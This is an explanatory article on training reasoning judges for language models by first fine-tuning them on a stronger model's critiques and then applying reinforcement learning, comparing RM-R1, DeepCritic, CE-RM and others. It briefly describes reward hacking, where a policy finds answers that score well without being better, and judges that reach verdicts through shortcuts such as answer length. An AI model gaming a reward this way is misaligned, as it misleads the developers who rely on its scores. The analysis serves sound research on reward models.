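# Training reasoning judges on a stronger model's critiques before reinforcement learning

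## Judges that write a critique before they decide

A reasoning judge is a language model that compares answers to the same request by writing a critique of them and then naming the better one. Developers use judges to score the output of other language models, either to rank those models or to train them. A two-stage method for building reasoning judges emerged in 2024 and 2025. First, a stronger model writes critiques and the judge learns to imitate them. Then reinforcement learning rewards the judge whenever its final choice agrees with a recorded preference.

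### Preference pairs, labels and reward models

A judge is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a request, two answers and a label that records which answer is preferred. In an example from *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One chatbot gives only a list of eleven symptoms. The other explains the disease, lists seven symptoms and advises seeing a doctor. The second answer is labelled as the preferred one.

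Labels can come from people who read both answers or from a model that does the same. They can also come from how the answers were made. In one coding collection, a model inserted bugs into working programs, so the buggy version was known to be the worse answer. Labels from any of these sources can be bad. Chen and colleagues discarded about 30% of the popular Skywork preference data because every rejected answer in that portion contained a certain formatting marker and no accepted answer did. A judge could have matched all of those labels by checking only for the marker.

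Reward models, which turn preferences into a usable score, are needed because reinforcement learning uses more answers than people could grade. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 sampled answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A program can grade mathematics and code by comparing the final number with the known one or by running tests. No comparable check exists for a condolence letter or travel advice, so a reward model has to grade these in place of a human reader.

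DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because the model being trained (the policy) tends to find answers that score well without being better, a failure known as reward hacking. It did use them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final round of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer risked the same failure. A reward model that was harder to exploit could be used for more steps.

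Most reward models have been scalar. A scalar reward model is a language model whose word-predicting output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number for an answer. It is trained to give the preferred answer in a pair a higher number than the other. Comparing answers by these numbers is quick and often accurate, but the model gives no reasons that a person could inspect. A generative reward model keeps the ordinary output layer and writes text that ends in a verdict. In the sickle-cell case, Chen and colleagues' judge first wrote a list of weighted criteria, giving accuracy a weight of 40%, and then assessed both answers against them before choosing the second.

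Writing a critique first does not guarantee a sound verdict. Chen and colleagues describe the reasoning of earlier generative judges as often superficial, and many of those judges did worse than scalar models. The two-stage recipe is meant to train the judge to check the answers as it writes the critique and to base its verdict on what it finds.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model an input and the output it should have produced, and adjusts the model's parameters to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of that output more probable. When another model wrote the output, this is a form of distillation, with the model that wrote it as the teacher and the model being trained as the student. A student judge learns the regular patterns in the teacher's critiques, including their layout, which criteria they use and how they weigh them. Nothing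 separates the teacher's good habits from its bad ones except any filtering the developers did beforehand.

In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model learns from its own outputs instead of copying text it is given. A program checks one property of each output, and training makes the outputs with higher rewards more probable. In mathematics, the program checks the final answer. For a judge, it checks whether the verdict matches the label on a preference pair. Most of the work on judges uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each output against other outputs for the same input.

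### From copying GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

The first fine-tuned judges were cheap replacements for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which researchers had begun to use as an evaluator. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) put the cost of using GPT-4 to grade four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items at over $2,000, and noted that OpenAI could change the model during a study. They had GPT-4 write 100,000 answers with feedback, each matching a preassigned score from 1 to 5, and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them. On 45 scoring rubrics, the fine-tuned model's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, close to GPT-4's 0.882.

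*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) applied the same plan to pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged answers to 105,000 tasks, and the student models learned from 100,000 of these. The smallest could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight GPUs. Unlike Prometheus, which writes its feedback first, JudgeLM gives its scores first and then its reasons if the user wants them. This saves time, but a language model writes from left to right, so the reasons cannot influence the scores.

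Zhu and colleagues report agreement above 90% between JudgeLM and GPT-4, higher than the agreement between people on a comparable test. That figure measures how well JudgeLM copied GPT-4, and a perfect copy would also reproduce GPT-4's mistakes. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) lists GPT-4 as the annotator of both the training and test data for JudgeLM and for Prometheus. According to its subtitle, a fine-tuned judge "is not a General Substitute for GPT-4".

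Imitation also gives a judge no examples of critiques to avoid. In 2024, some developers addressed this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on two outputs for the same input, making the better one more probable and the worse one less probable. For a judge, the outputs are two critiques of the same pair of responses, one ending in the right verdict and the other in the wrong one. Salesforce trained its SFR judges this way. However, DPO usually uses critiques collected in advance, so it doesn't correct the new mistakes a judge makes as it changes during training.

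Reinforcement learning does give that correction. In January 2025 DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with no supervised stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But people found its reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's long worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek kept solutions with correct answers and a readable format, had another of its models rewrite them, and had people check the results.

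Accounts differ on what this extra stage was for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two purposes, a fixed output format and stable training afterwards. DeepSeek's appendix calls the motive "primarily product-driven", meaning that users prefer reasoning they can follow. The stage-by-stage scores fit that description. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, reports that after the supervised stage alone the new model scored 71.7% on a test of following instructions, against 46.6% for R1-Zero. It scored only 59.0% on AIME, which the paper attributes to the small number of examples, and the next round of reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%. In mathematics, then, the supervised stage mostly taught the model how to present its reasoning, and it needed reinforcement learning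 to recover its accuracy.

Within months, DeepSeek-GRM and JudgeLRM, both from April 2025, applied reinforcement learning to judges. In May, RM-R1 used the full two-stage method, with supervised training on about 8,700 critiques followed by reinforcement learning on about 64,000 preference pairs. Each stage was meant to make up for a weakness of the other. Chen and colleagues found that a judge trained by reinforcement learning alone relied on surface features. In the sickle-cell case, it chose the bare list for being well organised and wide-ranging. They argue that a judge trained by distillation alone tends to overfit to patterns in the teacher's text.

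RM-R1 was modeled on DeepSeek's method but used a different source of training examples. DeepSeek's worked solutions came from a model in the same family as the student, while the critiques for RM-R1 came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. A judge trained on another family's critiques can pick up skills, and also faults, that its own family lacks.

Reinforcement learning has since become the standard tool. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning on preference data from mixed domains the mainstream approach for general-purpose generative reward models, but proposes replacing it with on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes the critique and a teacher scores each token.

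### Two opposite meanings of "cold start"

The term "cold start" has two conflicting meanings in this literature. DeepSeek uses "cold-start data" to mean the worked solutions for the supervised stage, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* accordingly calls that whole stage "cold-start" fine-tuning. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) and the newsletter Ahead of AI instead apply the term to R1-Zero, because it had no supervised stage. Chen and colleagues also use it in this second sense, calling reinforcement learning straight from an ordinary chat model "Cold Start RL" and contrasting it with "Warm Start RL", which follows distillation.

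*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes DeepSeek collecting the examples to reduce instability in the "early cold start phase" of reinforcement learning. The confusion may have arisen because "cold start" first referred to this unstable phase and was then applied to the examples meant to stabilize it. The unambiguous terms are "warm start", for supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's critiques before reinforcement learning, and "RL without a warm start", for training that skips this step.

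### What the benchmarks measure

Developers compare judges mostly by their scores on three public collections of labelled comparisons. The scores below, in percent, are from Chen and colleagues and cover two models that were strong at the time. One is a scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters. The other is GPT-4o, which wrote out its judgments and which OpenAI had not trained specially as a judge.

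| Benchmark | What it tests | Size | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | GPT-4o (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, harder chat, safety, reasoning | 2,985 pairs | 95.1 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench | Subtle differences of content, and resistance to style, in chat, safety, mathematics and code | 1,327 samples, each at three levels of difficulty | 70.9 | 72.5 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios | 25,845 instances | 70.5 | 73.8 |

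Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so the baseline for accuracy on pairs is 50%, and a score of 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. Besides pairs, RMB includes a best-of-N format, in which the judge must pick the best of several answers. Guessing is right less than half the time in that format, so the baseline for any score that pools the two is below 50%.

A later and larger version of Prometheus scored 74.5% on RewardBench overall but 47.1% on the 456 harder chat pairs, which is indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. SynRM, which Chen and colleagues class among the reasoning judges, scored only 38.0% on the 358 ordinary chat pairs. A judge that guessed would almost never score that low, so something in the model or in the way it was run must have biased it toward the wrong answer.

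The three benchmarks rank models differently. The scalar model leads GPT-4o by more than eight points on RewardBench but trails it on the other two. RewardBench is the oldest of the three, and its scores are closest to the maximum. Chen and colleagues flag some of its high scorers for possible contamination, meaning their training data may include test material. The overall RewardBench score is also a plain average of four categories, so the 358 ordinary chat pairs count as much as categories two to four times their size. Small gaps are unreliable too, because on the harder chat pairs a judge whose true accuracy is 80% can easily score three or four points above or below that. A claim that one training method beats another is more credible if it also holds on RM-Bench and RMB.

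### What the second stage adds and what the first leaves behind

The best reason to expect reinforcement learning to add something after training on a strong teacher's critiques is that the labels can carry information the teacher lacked. A judge corrected against them might outperform the model it learned from. The second stage might also only refine what the critiques had already taught. Which of these happens is the first question about the recipe, and scores taken before and after each stage can partly answer it.

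The second question is whether the student picks up the teacher's errors. If Claude or o3 favours a certain kind of wrong answer, the student may learn that preference along with the format and the criteria. Reinforcement learning corrects the student's verdict only where the labels disagree with it. If the labels share the teacher's error, or no training pair involves it, the student could keep the error and still score well.

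## What a critique trace is and how the teacher is made to write one

In the first stage of training, the student imitates written critiques, which preference pairs don't include. A stronger model, the teacher, therefore writes them. A critique trace is all the text the teacher writes, from the first line of the assessment to the verdict. Developers have used several methods to get teachers to write traces, and the method affects which pairs end up in the training set and how trustworthy the reasoning in it is.

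### The parts of a trace

Chen and colleagues set out the parts of a trace in their instructions to RM-R1. The judge first classifies the request as reasoning or chat. Reasoning requests involve mathematics, code, specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers open conversation, stylistic rewriting, safety questions and general requests for help.

If the request is classified as reasoning, the judge solves the problem itself and writes down its solution before assessing either answer. If it is classified as chat, the judge writes criteria specific to that request, gives each one a weight and justifies the choice. It then compares the two answers, tagging quoted and paraphrased passages separately, and ends with a verdict in a fixed, machine-readable format.

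In the sickle-cell case, the judge put accuracy first because it considered correct medical information so important, followed by comprehensiveness (30%), clarity (20%) and helpfulness (10%). It marked the bare list down for including symptoms, such as vision loss, that it considered untypical of the disease. The label confirms only the judge's choice of the second answer. The judge's criteria and weights can't be checked because nobody recorded the right ones for this pair.

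*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) arranges the trace differently. It trains a judge to score one answer at a time, from 0 to 10 in half points. The judge writes its criteria from the request alone, then reads the answer and gives it a sub-score on each criterion. Hu and colleagues first tried this order on their teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. It scored 79.8% on RM-Bench when it graded answers directly, 81.5% when it wrote criteria with each answer in view, and 83.0% when it wrote them before seeing any answer.

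Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search*, build a judge that scores how well a post on a Chinese social media platform fits a search query, on a five-point scale from −1 to 3. Its trace has three steps, with a score after each. The judge first compares the meaning of the query and the post. It then applies the company's rules to set an upper limit on the score, and uses both results to decide the final score. Under one rule, if a user asks for a comparison of several things and the post covers only one of them in detail, the post can score at most 1.

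Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) impose no such structure in *Think-RM*. They train the judge on a reasoning model's raw reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens and often revisits earlier steps. In one sample trace, the judge first favours the more complete of two recipes for an Indonesian tofu dish, then notices that it uses ordinary soy sauce where the dish calls for a sweet kind, and changes its assessment.

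### Three ways to obtain a trace

Developers obtain a filtered trace by showing the teacher the pair without the label. The teacher writes a critique and a verdict, and the developers keep the trace only if the verdict matches the label. Many papers call this rejection sampling.

To produce a label-conditioned trace, researchers first tell the teacher which answer is preferred, then ask it to explain why. This makes the verdict correct by construction, so checking it can't help assess the critique.

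A repaired trace starts as a critique in which the teacher reached the wrong verdict. The same model or another one then revises it. The reviser may know the label or may have to find the mistake without it.

These methods cover different pairs. Filtering drops every pair the teacher gets wrong, so the training set has fewer of the kinds of pairs the teacher judges poorly. A teacher that is given the label can supply a trace for every pair, including those it couldn't judge correctly by itself. Repair recovers some of the difficult pairs, and the quality of those traces depends on what information the reviser had.

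### How the RM-R1 traces came about

*RM-R1* gives two accounts of how its traces were made. In the main text, Chen and colleagues ask an "oracle" model such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain why the preferred answer won, then append the label. On that account, all the traces would be label-conditioned.

According to the appendix, Claude wrote the first traces, and about 25% of them were wrong, mostly on the harder chat comparisons. Chen and colleagues then gave o3 the original prompt, Claude's failed trace and the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a new trace that reached that verdict.

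The appendix's account is more believable. A model given the preferred answer would be unlikely to write critiques favoring the other one a quarter of the time, so Claude must not have been given the label. If so, about 6,500 of the 8,700 traces are Claude's filtered traces, and the remaining 2,200 or so are repaired traces that o3 wrote after being given the answer. Together they cover about 12% of the 72,000 training pairs. Filtering alone would have removed a quarter of the traces, mostly from hard chat.

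Chen and colleagues deliberately had Claude write critiques first and o3 write them only where Claude had failed. In their experience, Claude did very well on easier tasks and paid attention to safety, while o3 did better on harder tasks but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety. They call these observations qualitative and give no figures. If they are right, both teachers are biased, and the order determines which part of the training set each one influences. Most of o3's influence would be in the hard chat comparisons.

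In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) repaired traces without ever showing the teacher the human labels. Their judge goes through a solution to a mathematics problem step by step and reports the first wrong step. The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, critiqued each step separately. In a second round, it either checked the step by another method or looked for flaws in its first critique. Yang and colleagues kept a solution only if the second-round verdicts on all its steps matched the human labels, which left about 4,500 traces.

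The second round helped more often on incorrect steps than on correct ones. Among the steps in the final set, the teacher's first critique had been wrong on 565 of 4,100 incorrect steps (14%) and 738 of 23,706 correct steps (3%). Without the second round, the set would have lost many of the cases in which a mistake was hard to spot. Critiques repaired in the second round make up about 5% of the step critiques, a much smaller share than in RM-R1.

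For each step, Qwen merged its two critiques into one, following two human-written examples. Where the first critique was wrong, the student reads the mistaken judgement followed by its correction. In RM-R1, by contrast, o3's new trace replaces Claude's failed one.

### Strict and loose filters

Most other systems rely on filtering alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o compare pairs of generated images and kept the traces that ended in the right answer. They used 5,000 traces for the warm start of a judge called UnifiedReward-Think. The traces covered only image generation, but the judge also had to assess video and answers to questions about images.

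Zeng and colleagues applied the same rule on a much larger scale. Twenty-five annotators spent three months scoring a million query-post pairs. Zeng and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 write the traces and kept those whose final score matched the annotators'. The filter changed the mix of scores in the data, so they duplicated some examples and dropped others to restore the original proportions. That left 500,000 traces, of which they used 150,000 for the warm start. This kind of resampling can't restore the particular posts that DeepSeek-R1 misjudged, so those stay missing even when each score has the right number of examples.

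In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write traces for 200,000 pairs that combine images and text. They gave it up to three attempts to match each label and recorded how many it needed as a measure of difficulty. Pairs that took two or more attempts, or that GPT-4o never got right, became the data for reinforcement learning.

Hong and colleagues gave their teacher, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B, ten attempts at each pair. They kept the longest trace with the right verdict because they thought longer traces contain more self-checking. Judges trained on the longest correct traces were more accurate than judges trained on the shortest, but they also wrote more.

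They discarded a pair only if the teacher, QwQ-32B, failed to match the human label in all ten attempts, but only 6,000 of about 10,000 pairs remained. A teacher guessing at random between two answers would fail all ten attempts on about one pair in a thousand. If this rule accounts for the whole loss, QwQ-32B persistently disagreed with the human label on most of the missing pairs, and the student never saw a trace for them. When the teacher also had to match the strength of the preference on a six-point scale, 4,000 pairs remained.

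*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to recognise a person's writing style from a few samples. The labels follow from how each pair of texts was built. The preferred text is another piece by the same author, or a sample with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The rejected text comes from a different author or from a language model, which writes either something off-topic or an imitation of the author. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct helped to build the pairs and wrote the traces, each with a score for both texts. Li and colleagues dropped traces that contradicted the labels and kept about 17,200 examples. On the imitation pairs, a teacher could pass this filter by recognising machine-written prose, without understanding the author's style.

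Hu and colleagues filtered most strictly. Qwen3-Max wrote three sets of criteria for each request and evaluated both answers three times under each set, for 18 evaluations per pair. Within every set, all three scores for the preferred answer had to be higher than all three for the other. For each remaining pair, Hu and colleagues took the set of criteria whose scores varied least and discarded the pair if even those scores varied too much. Then they picked the evaluation with the median score. They started with about 12,000 pairs, chosen because they were hard for a small model, and got a trace from about 2,200 of them.

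| Judge | Source | Teacher | Rule for the traces | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then o3 | Verdict matches the label; o3 rewrites the failures knowing the label | About 8,700 |
| DeepCritic | Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Verdicts on all steps match after a second critique | About 4,500 |
| Think-RM | Hong and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Longest correct trace out of ten | 6,000, or 4,000 with strength of preference |
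| CE-RM | Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | All 27 comparisons favour the preferred answer | About 2,200 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Final answer matches the label | 5,000 |
| R1-Reward | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to three attempts to match the label | 200,000 |
| Xiaohongshu search judge | Zeng and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Final score matches the annotators' | 150,000 used, out of 500,000 |
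| PersRM-R1 | Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Scores agree with how the pair was built | About 17,200 |

### Right verdicts reached by luck

A filter on verdicts also keeps traces whose reasoning had nothing to do with the result. For example, a teacher that understands 60 out of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40 would get all 60 right and, on average, 20 of the guesses, so its accuracy would be 80%. The filter would keep 80 traces, and a quarter of them would be lucky guesses. These would look like the rest, with criteria, a comparison and a correct verdict.

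For other teachers, the share of lucky traces can be estimated from accuracy. If every error comes from a guess between two answers, there is on average one lucky guess for each wrong one. So for a teacher with accuracy *a*, (1 − *a*)/*a* of the traces left after filtering are lucky. Claude was right on 75% of the RM-R1 pairs, so one in three of its filtered traces would be lucky.

Real teachers don't always either understand a pair or guess at random. A teacher that is confidently wrong about some pairs gets none of them right by luck, which lowers the share. The share can rise if the teacher relies on a crude habit, such as preferring the longer answer. If it did that on the 40 pairs it didn't understand and was right on 28 of them, 28 of the 88 surviving traces would have verdicts based on length.

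Extra attempts make the problem worse, because a teacher that guesses wrong can guess again. With three attempts, the imagined teacher gets 35 of its 40 guessed pairs past the filter, and 37% of the kept traces are lucky. With ten attempts, nearly all 40 get through and the lucky share reaches 40%. More attempts also recover pairs on which the teacher slipped, but the filter can't separate those from lucky guesses. In R1-Reward, the pairs that GPT-4o guessed right the first time also stay out of the reinforcement-learning data, so the second stage doesn't revisit them.

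CE-RM's requirement of repeated agreement removes almost all pure guesses. If Qwen3-Max had scored answers at random, all three scores for the preferred answer would have been higher than all three for the other answer about once in 20 tries under one set of criteria, and about once in 8,000 under all three sets. The rule does not remove consistent biases, because a teacher that always favours longer answers will prefer the same answer all 27 times.

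Wang and colleagues argue that the format of the trace can guard against verdicts that are right by luck. They acknowledge that models often write plausible reasoning but reach the answer by a shortcut, so their judge scores each image on several dimensions and adds up the scores to get the verdict. They conclude that a correct verdict "implicitly validates the reasoning trajectory". Their argument is about reinforcement learning, but filtering the teacher's traces by verdict relies on the same assumption. Adding up the scores ensures that the verdict follows from them, but not that they reflect the images, because a model could pick a winner first and then fill in scores that produce it.

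A trace that reaches the expected verdict through a false argument can be very hard to spot. Yang and colleagues illustrate the quality of their trained judge with a problem about four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. The solution under review calls the smallest integer *x*, writes the sum as 4*x* + 12 = *y*², and concludes that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be divisible by 4. Yang and colleagues present this step as an error, and their judge also rejects it, wrongly arguing at length that *y* only has to be even.

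The judge overlooked that *x* is even. Dividing the equation by 4 gives *x* + 3 = (*y*/2)². The left side is odd, so *y*/2 is also odd. This makes *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 multiples of 4, as the solution claimed. In the smallest case, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, *y* is 6 and the two multiples are 4 and 8. One could still fault the solution for omitting the proof, but the judge's refutation is wrong, and a filter that checks only verdicts would keep it.

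### Arguments written towards a given answer

A teacher that knows the label doesn't depend on luck to reach the correct answer, but it may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen. This often does no harm, because the reason for an answer can be much easier to see once the teacher knows the answer is right. o3 also had Claude's failed critique for comparison, so many of its rewrites may well identify what Claude missed.

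When the teacher can't find the real reason an answer won, it still has to write one. RM-R1's chat format makes this easy because the teacher chooses the criteria and their weights. It can give comprehensiveness 40% if it knows the longer answer won, or clarity 40% if the shorter one did, and either trace would look as though the criteria had come first. The student learns to write such criteria but won't have the label that shaped them. CE-RM rules this out by having Qwen3-Max write its criteria before it sees either answer.

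Wrong labels are another problem. Suppose 10 of every 100 labels are wrong. A teacher that knows the labels will argue for the worse answer in all 10 cases. A teacher that judges blind and picks the better answer 80% of the time will agree with 72 of the 90 correct labels and only 2 of the wrong ones, so filtering for agreement would leave 74 traces, 2 of them bad.

RM-R1's mixed procedure gets this benefit for Claude's traces, but it sends most of the mislabelled pairs to o3. Claude disagreed with the label on about 25 pairs in 100. If 10 labels in 100 were wrong, and Claude's mistakes were unrelated to the label errors, Claude would have been right in about 8 of those 25 disagreements. o3 would then have replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one in nearly a third of its rewrites, or some 700 traces. The 10% is an assumption, but at 5% the share would still be about one rewrite in six.

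Blind repair, as in DeepCritic, largely avoids this because the teacher moves to a wrong label only if its second look also goes wrong. However, it loses the pairs on which the second look fails. Developers who prefer to reveal the label could test the teacher by giving it the opposite label for the same pair. If it writes an equally persuasive critique for the other answer, its critiques are poor evidence that it understood the pair.

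## What supervised training on the traces gives the judge

The student learns to imitate the traces in much the same way, whoever wrote them and however the developers filtered them. Many developers consider this stage essential, but published comparisons give different results on how much it helps a judge that later goes through reinforcement learning.

### The loss and the settings

Chen and colleagues treat the request and the two answers as one input, *x*, and the trace with its verdict as one output, *y*. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the output:

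$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log r_\theta\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\right)$$

The outer sum runs over the training examples and the inner one over the tokens of each trace. The term *r*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, assigns to the teacher's next token given the input and the teacher's preceding tokens. A token the student gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 99% adds 0.01. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something different from the teacher.

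Hong and colleagues write the same loss as two terms, one for the reasoning and one for the verdict that follows it. The verdict term is usually tiny, because the verdict might be only one token ("A" or "B") in a trace of 500, and the critique before it has normally made the winner obvious. Nearly everything the student learns about choosing an answer therefore comes from the earlier text. The loss also doesn't measure the quality of the student's own critiques. During training the student continues the teacher's text, but when it judges alone it has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

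Some developers leave part of the trace out of the loss. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, which can write and run short programs while it compares answers. Its training loss excludes the programs' printed results, because the computer supplies them and the judge doesn't need to predict them.

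For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues made a single pass over the 8,700 traces in batches of 128, or about 68 updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 7-billion-parameter model, 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the 14-billion and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 32-billion. This little training can easily change how a model writes but is less likely to teach it much new medicine or mathematics.

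### Format, length, criteria and knowledge

A judge that improves after this stage may have gained any of four things, and a benchmark score doesn't distinguish them.

The simplest thing the judge learns from the traces is the output format. If a program can't find a verdict in 10% of a judge's outputs, the judge can lose up to ten points, and fixing the format would look like better judgement. Counting the unreadable outputs before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from format. For recent models and simple verdicts, it's probably very little. Xu and colleagues found format errors in only 0.97% of cases with an untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Format matters more when the prompt is elaborate. Zeng and colleagues report that in their early tests of RL without a warm start, the Xiaohongshu search judge often failed to follow the three scoring steps.

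The student may also learn to reason at length. Hong and colleagues tested this by comparing training on the longest correct traces with training on the shortest, and the longest worked better. They later used reinforcement learning to reduce the resulting wordiness.

If the gain comes from length, it should appear mainly in mathematics and code, where a judge can work out the answer. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) supports this. It compares RRM, a reasoning judge, with DirectJudge, which starts from the same model and learns from the same pairs but gives its verdict immediately. At 32 billion parameters, RRM scored 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, compared with 90.9% for DirectJudge. On the harder chat pairs, RRM scored 81.1% and DirectJudge 85.1%.

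Better criteria should help most in chat, where nobody can calculate the right answer. Researchers could isolate this effect by putting the teacher's criteria for each pair into an untrained student's prompt. If that student judged as well as the trained one, it had lacked only the ability to choose good criteria.

Knowledge is the hardest of the four for the student to get without the traces. If the student lacked a fact, it would fail when asked for it directly, and it would rarely find the right reason for a verdict even in a hundred attempts at the same pair. Any gain from the traces would also appear mostly in the subjects they covered. Wang and colleagues describe their 5,000 traces as activating an ability the model already had. After both stages of training, their judge beat earlier judges even when it gave its verdict without writing any reasoning. This suggests that training changed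 more than the length of its output, though we can't tell from this result which stage was responsible.

### RM-R1's ablation

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their recipe on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, by adding them one at a time. The simplest version used reinforcement learning with a prompt that asked only for an evaluation and a verdict. The second version's prompt asked for weighted criteria on every request, and the third used RM-R1's own prompt, which treats reasoning and chat differently. The full recipe adds the warm start. The scores are percentages on RewardBench.

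| Version | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| RL without a warm start | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| The same, with criteria | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| The same, with criteria and sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Full RM-R1, with a warm start | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

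The full recipe scores 5.6 points higher than the untrained model. Reinforcement learning alone gains 5.0 points, and training on the teacher's traces first adds the other 0.6. Most of that 0.6 comes from ordinary chat, where the score rises from 92.3% to 95.3%, or about 11 of the 358 pairs. The untrained model scored 95.8% on chat, so the warm start only recovers most of what reinforcement learning alone lost. The reasoning score falls from 96.3% to 95.2%.

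Chen and colleagues report one score per version, with no repeated runs or error bars. If the benchmark's pairs are a random sample of the pairs a judge might be given, an average at this level has a standard error of about 0.6 points, as large as the gap. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that implies because both judges were tested on the same pairs, but a second training run could also have changed either score. The last step also changed the reward, since only the versions without a warm start earned points for correct format. Chen and colleagues say they also tried a format reward in the full recipe and saw no significant difference.

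They nevertheless conclude that sorting, traces and reinforcement learning are "all indispensable", and that distillation improves performance "across all axes". Their table contradicts the second claim, since performance on reasoning got worse. It doesn't support the first either, because the judge scored 90.8% without the traces, so they evidently aren't indispensable on this benchmark.

The warm start may be more useful than this ablation suggests, for two reasons. First, RewardBench scores were already near the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. Second, Chen and colleagues ran the ablation only on the largest of their three models, where the benefit should be smallest. They argue that weaker models need the traces most because those models fail to find good criteria for chat by trial and error.

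### Traces compared with labels

Another experiment in *RM-R1* gives better evidence that the traces help. Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the distillation examples, once to give only the preferred answer and once to write the whole trace, without reinforcement learning in either case. The version trained on traces scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 88.8% for the answer-only version. It scored 76.3% compared with 74.8% on RM-Bench, and 72.0% compared with 66.9% on RMB.

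RMB is so large that sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap of five points. Adding more labels didn't close the gap either. When trained to give only verdicts on the full set of about 72,000 pairs, the model scored 65.9% on RMB, slightly lower than with an eighth of the data. The traces therefore improved the judge's RMB score in a way that labels alone did not.

It is unclear what the judge gained from training on the traces. The version trained on them writes a critique before each verdict and the other doesn't, so the extra reasoning at test time could explain the difference between them without any better criteria or new knowledge. A judge trained by RL without a warm start also writes critiques, so its RMB score would help settle this, but Chen and colleagues report the five-row ablation only for RewardBench, where traces made the least difference.

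Zeng and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar comparison. Their model, fine-tuned on 200,000 labels, gave the right score out of five for 78.6% of a random sample of query-post pairs. Fine-tuned on 150,000 traces instead, it was right for only 59.4%, and using 500,000 traces raised this to 63.1%. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on 150,000 traces outperformed the one trained on labels, so the traces were a usable starting point even though fine-tuning on them alone produced a poor judge.

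One possible reason is that when the output is only a label, all of the training goes into predicting it, whereas in a long trace the label is only a few of the hundreds of tokens that count toward the loss. The right label here also depends on fine distinctions between neighbouring scores that the company's annotators had learned to draw. The trace contains two earlier scores as well, and a student that gets one of them wrong may carry the error into the final label. Both problems are milder for a general judge choosing between two answers.

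### Smaller judges and the writing-style task

Li and colleagues ran the comparison that *RM-R1* lacks, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the accuracy of their writing-style judge, PersRM-R1, on authors who weren't in its training data. The last column also uses kinds of writing that weren't in that data, such as blogs and chat logs.

| Training | News articles | Mixed genres | Unseen genres |
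|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Warm start only | 86.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 |
| RL without a warm start | 83.7 | 84.2 | 80.2 |
| Warm start, then RL | 93.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 |

Here the warm start adds 10 to 12 points over reinforcement learning alone, compared with 0.6 in the RM-R1 ablation. The test sets are small, with 334 pairs in the two standard sets combined and 439 in the third, but a gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

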